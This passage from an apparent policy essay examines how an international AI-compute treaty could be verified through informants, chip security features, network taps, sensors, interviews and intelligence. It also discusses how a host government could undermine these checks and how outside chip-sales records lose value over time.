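Repression that makes each person ten times less likely to speak has about the same effect as reducing the number who know from 500 to 50, and a state can do both. People's decisions to speak also aren't independent, since one well-publicised arrest frightens the whole staff, so the figures for large groups probably overstate the chance that someone will speak.

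Less repressive governments can deter informants too. An American engineer could be prosecuted for telling an inspectorate with Chinese members about a classified chip programme. Each party would therefore have to make such reports legal in advance and trust the other to respect its own law.

Informants are safest outside the host state. The Moscow laboratory's former director spoke publicly only after he had left Russia. A treaty could let inspectors take engineers and their families abroad for interviews, as a UN resolution on Iraq allowed in 2002. The host state would still decide who received a passport, but a refusal to let any of its yield engineers travel would be useful information for inspectors. Informants who bring documents are more useful than those who offer only a story, because inspectors can compare a batch record with the factory's declared wafer count. This matters when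 the host state may send false informants to waste the inspectors' time or discredit the real ones.

### Six layers under one government

Baker and colleagues combine many of these methods into six "largely independent" layers of verification. They argue that each layer, fully implemented, could verify compliance on its own. They treat satellite images and public information as less robust supplements.

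| Layer | How it works | What the host state could control |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of their work for confidential analysis | Design and manufacture |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Access to the building |
| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar instruments help to estimate total computing, and secure computers rerun samples of it | Access to the building |
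| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Police, courts and passports |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Police, courts and passports |
| National intelligence | Other states collect their own information | Secrecy and deception |

A technical failure in one layer would not disable the others. For example, a flaw in a chip's security features would not stop a power meter from working or a whistleblower from coming forward. But a single government can interfere with the first five layers in the table through its companies, its control of buildings and its police. Only national intelligence works without the host state's cooperation, though it can still be deceived.

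If six independent layers each missed 20% of violations, together they would miss fewer than one in 10,000. But if there is a 30% chance that the government has defeated the first five, and the sixth, intelligence, misses 60% of violations, the overall miss rate is about 18%. That is the same rate as for the three ordinary checks and one outside check at the start.

That calculation assumes the state can defeat the layers without anyone noticing. This is plausible for chips that its own companies design and build, and for frightened employees. It is less plausible for network taps and sensors if both sides build them, foreign inspectors install them and the readings go abroad immediately. The host state could still shut the inspectors out, but they would know it. If the state's own officials installed and maintained the devices, it could secretly falsify the readings.

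The technical layers also don't exist yet in a form that a treaty could rely on. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around the chip features, taps and sensors until research advances substantially. For now, a treaty would depend on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence, and the host state's police have power over both the whistleblowers and the people interviewed.

### How outside evidence loses its value

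Old sales records cover a shrinking share of the world's chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If total capacity grows at the same rate, the chips sold to date will make up 40% of it in a year and 16% in two years. New foreign sales will create new records, but those records won't cover chips that a state makes at home.

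The records also become less reliable over time as owners resell chips, companies close, and hardware breaks. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* starts in 2022 for Nvidia and later for other designers, and doesn't subtract retired chips. These gaps make little difference to an estimate of world capacity, because recent sales make up most of the total, but they matter more to an inspector who wants to know what happened to 20,000 particular chips from 2023.

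China has already moved part of its AI chip supply to where foreign companies can't observe it. By April 2026, Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated performance. The foreign records that are still useful cover memory and chipmaking machines, and they too will become less useful as Chinese suppliers improve. Outside evidence about the United States could also decline, because TSMC is building chip factories in Arizona, and American courts and officials could reach records kept there.

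How quickly this will happen is uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten think the supply chain is unlikely to disperse in the coming years. Epoch AI expects Huawei to fall from just under 4% of Nvidia's computing output in 2026 to perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. But a state can become self-sufficient while producing little, and a small output that no foreign supplier can see may be enough for a secret project.

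Ansari is more concerned about the time needed to replace this evidence. He cites an estimate that developing secure monitoring features for chips would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. If work began now, that point would come between 2032 and 2034. China may be making its own advanced lithography machines by then, so the foreign records could become less useful just as chips with the monitoring features become common.

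Governments can start preserving existing records before a treaty is in place. Each quarter, chip, memory and equipment makers could give several countries a hash of their sales ledgers. The hash would not reveal customers or prices, but if a treaty later required the ledgers, it would show whether they had been changed since.
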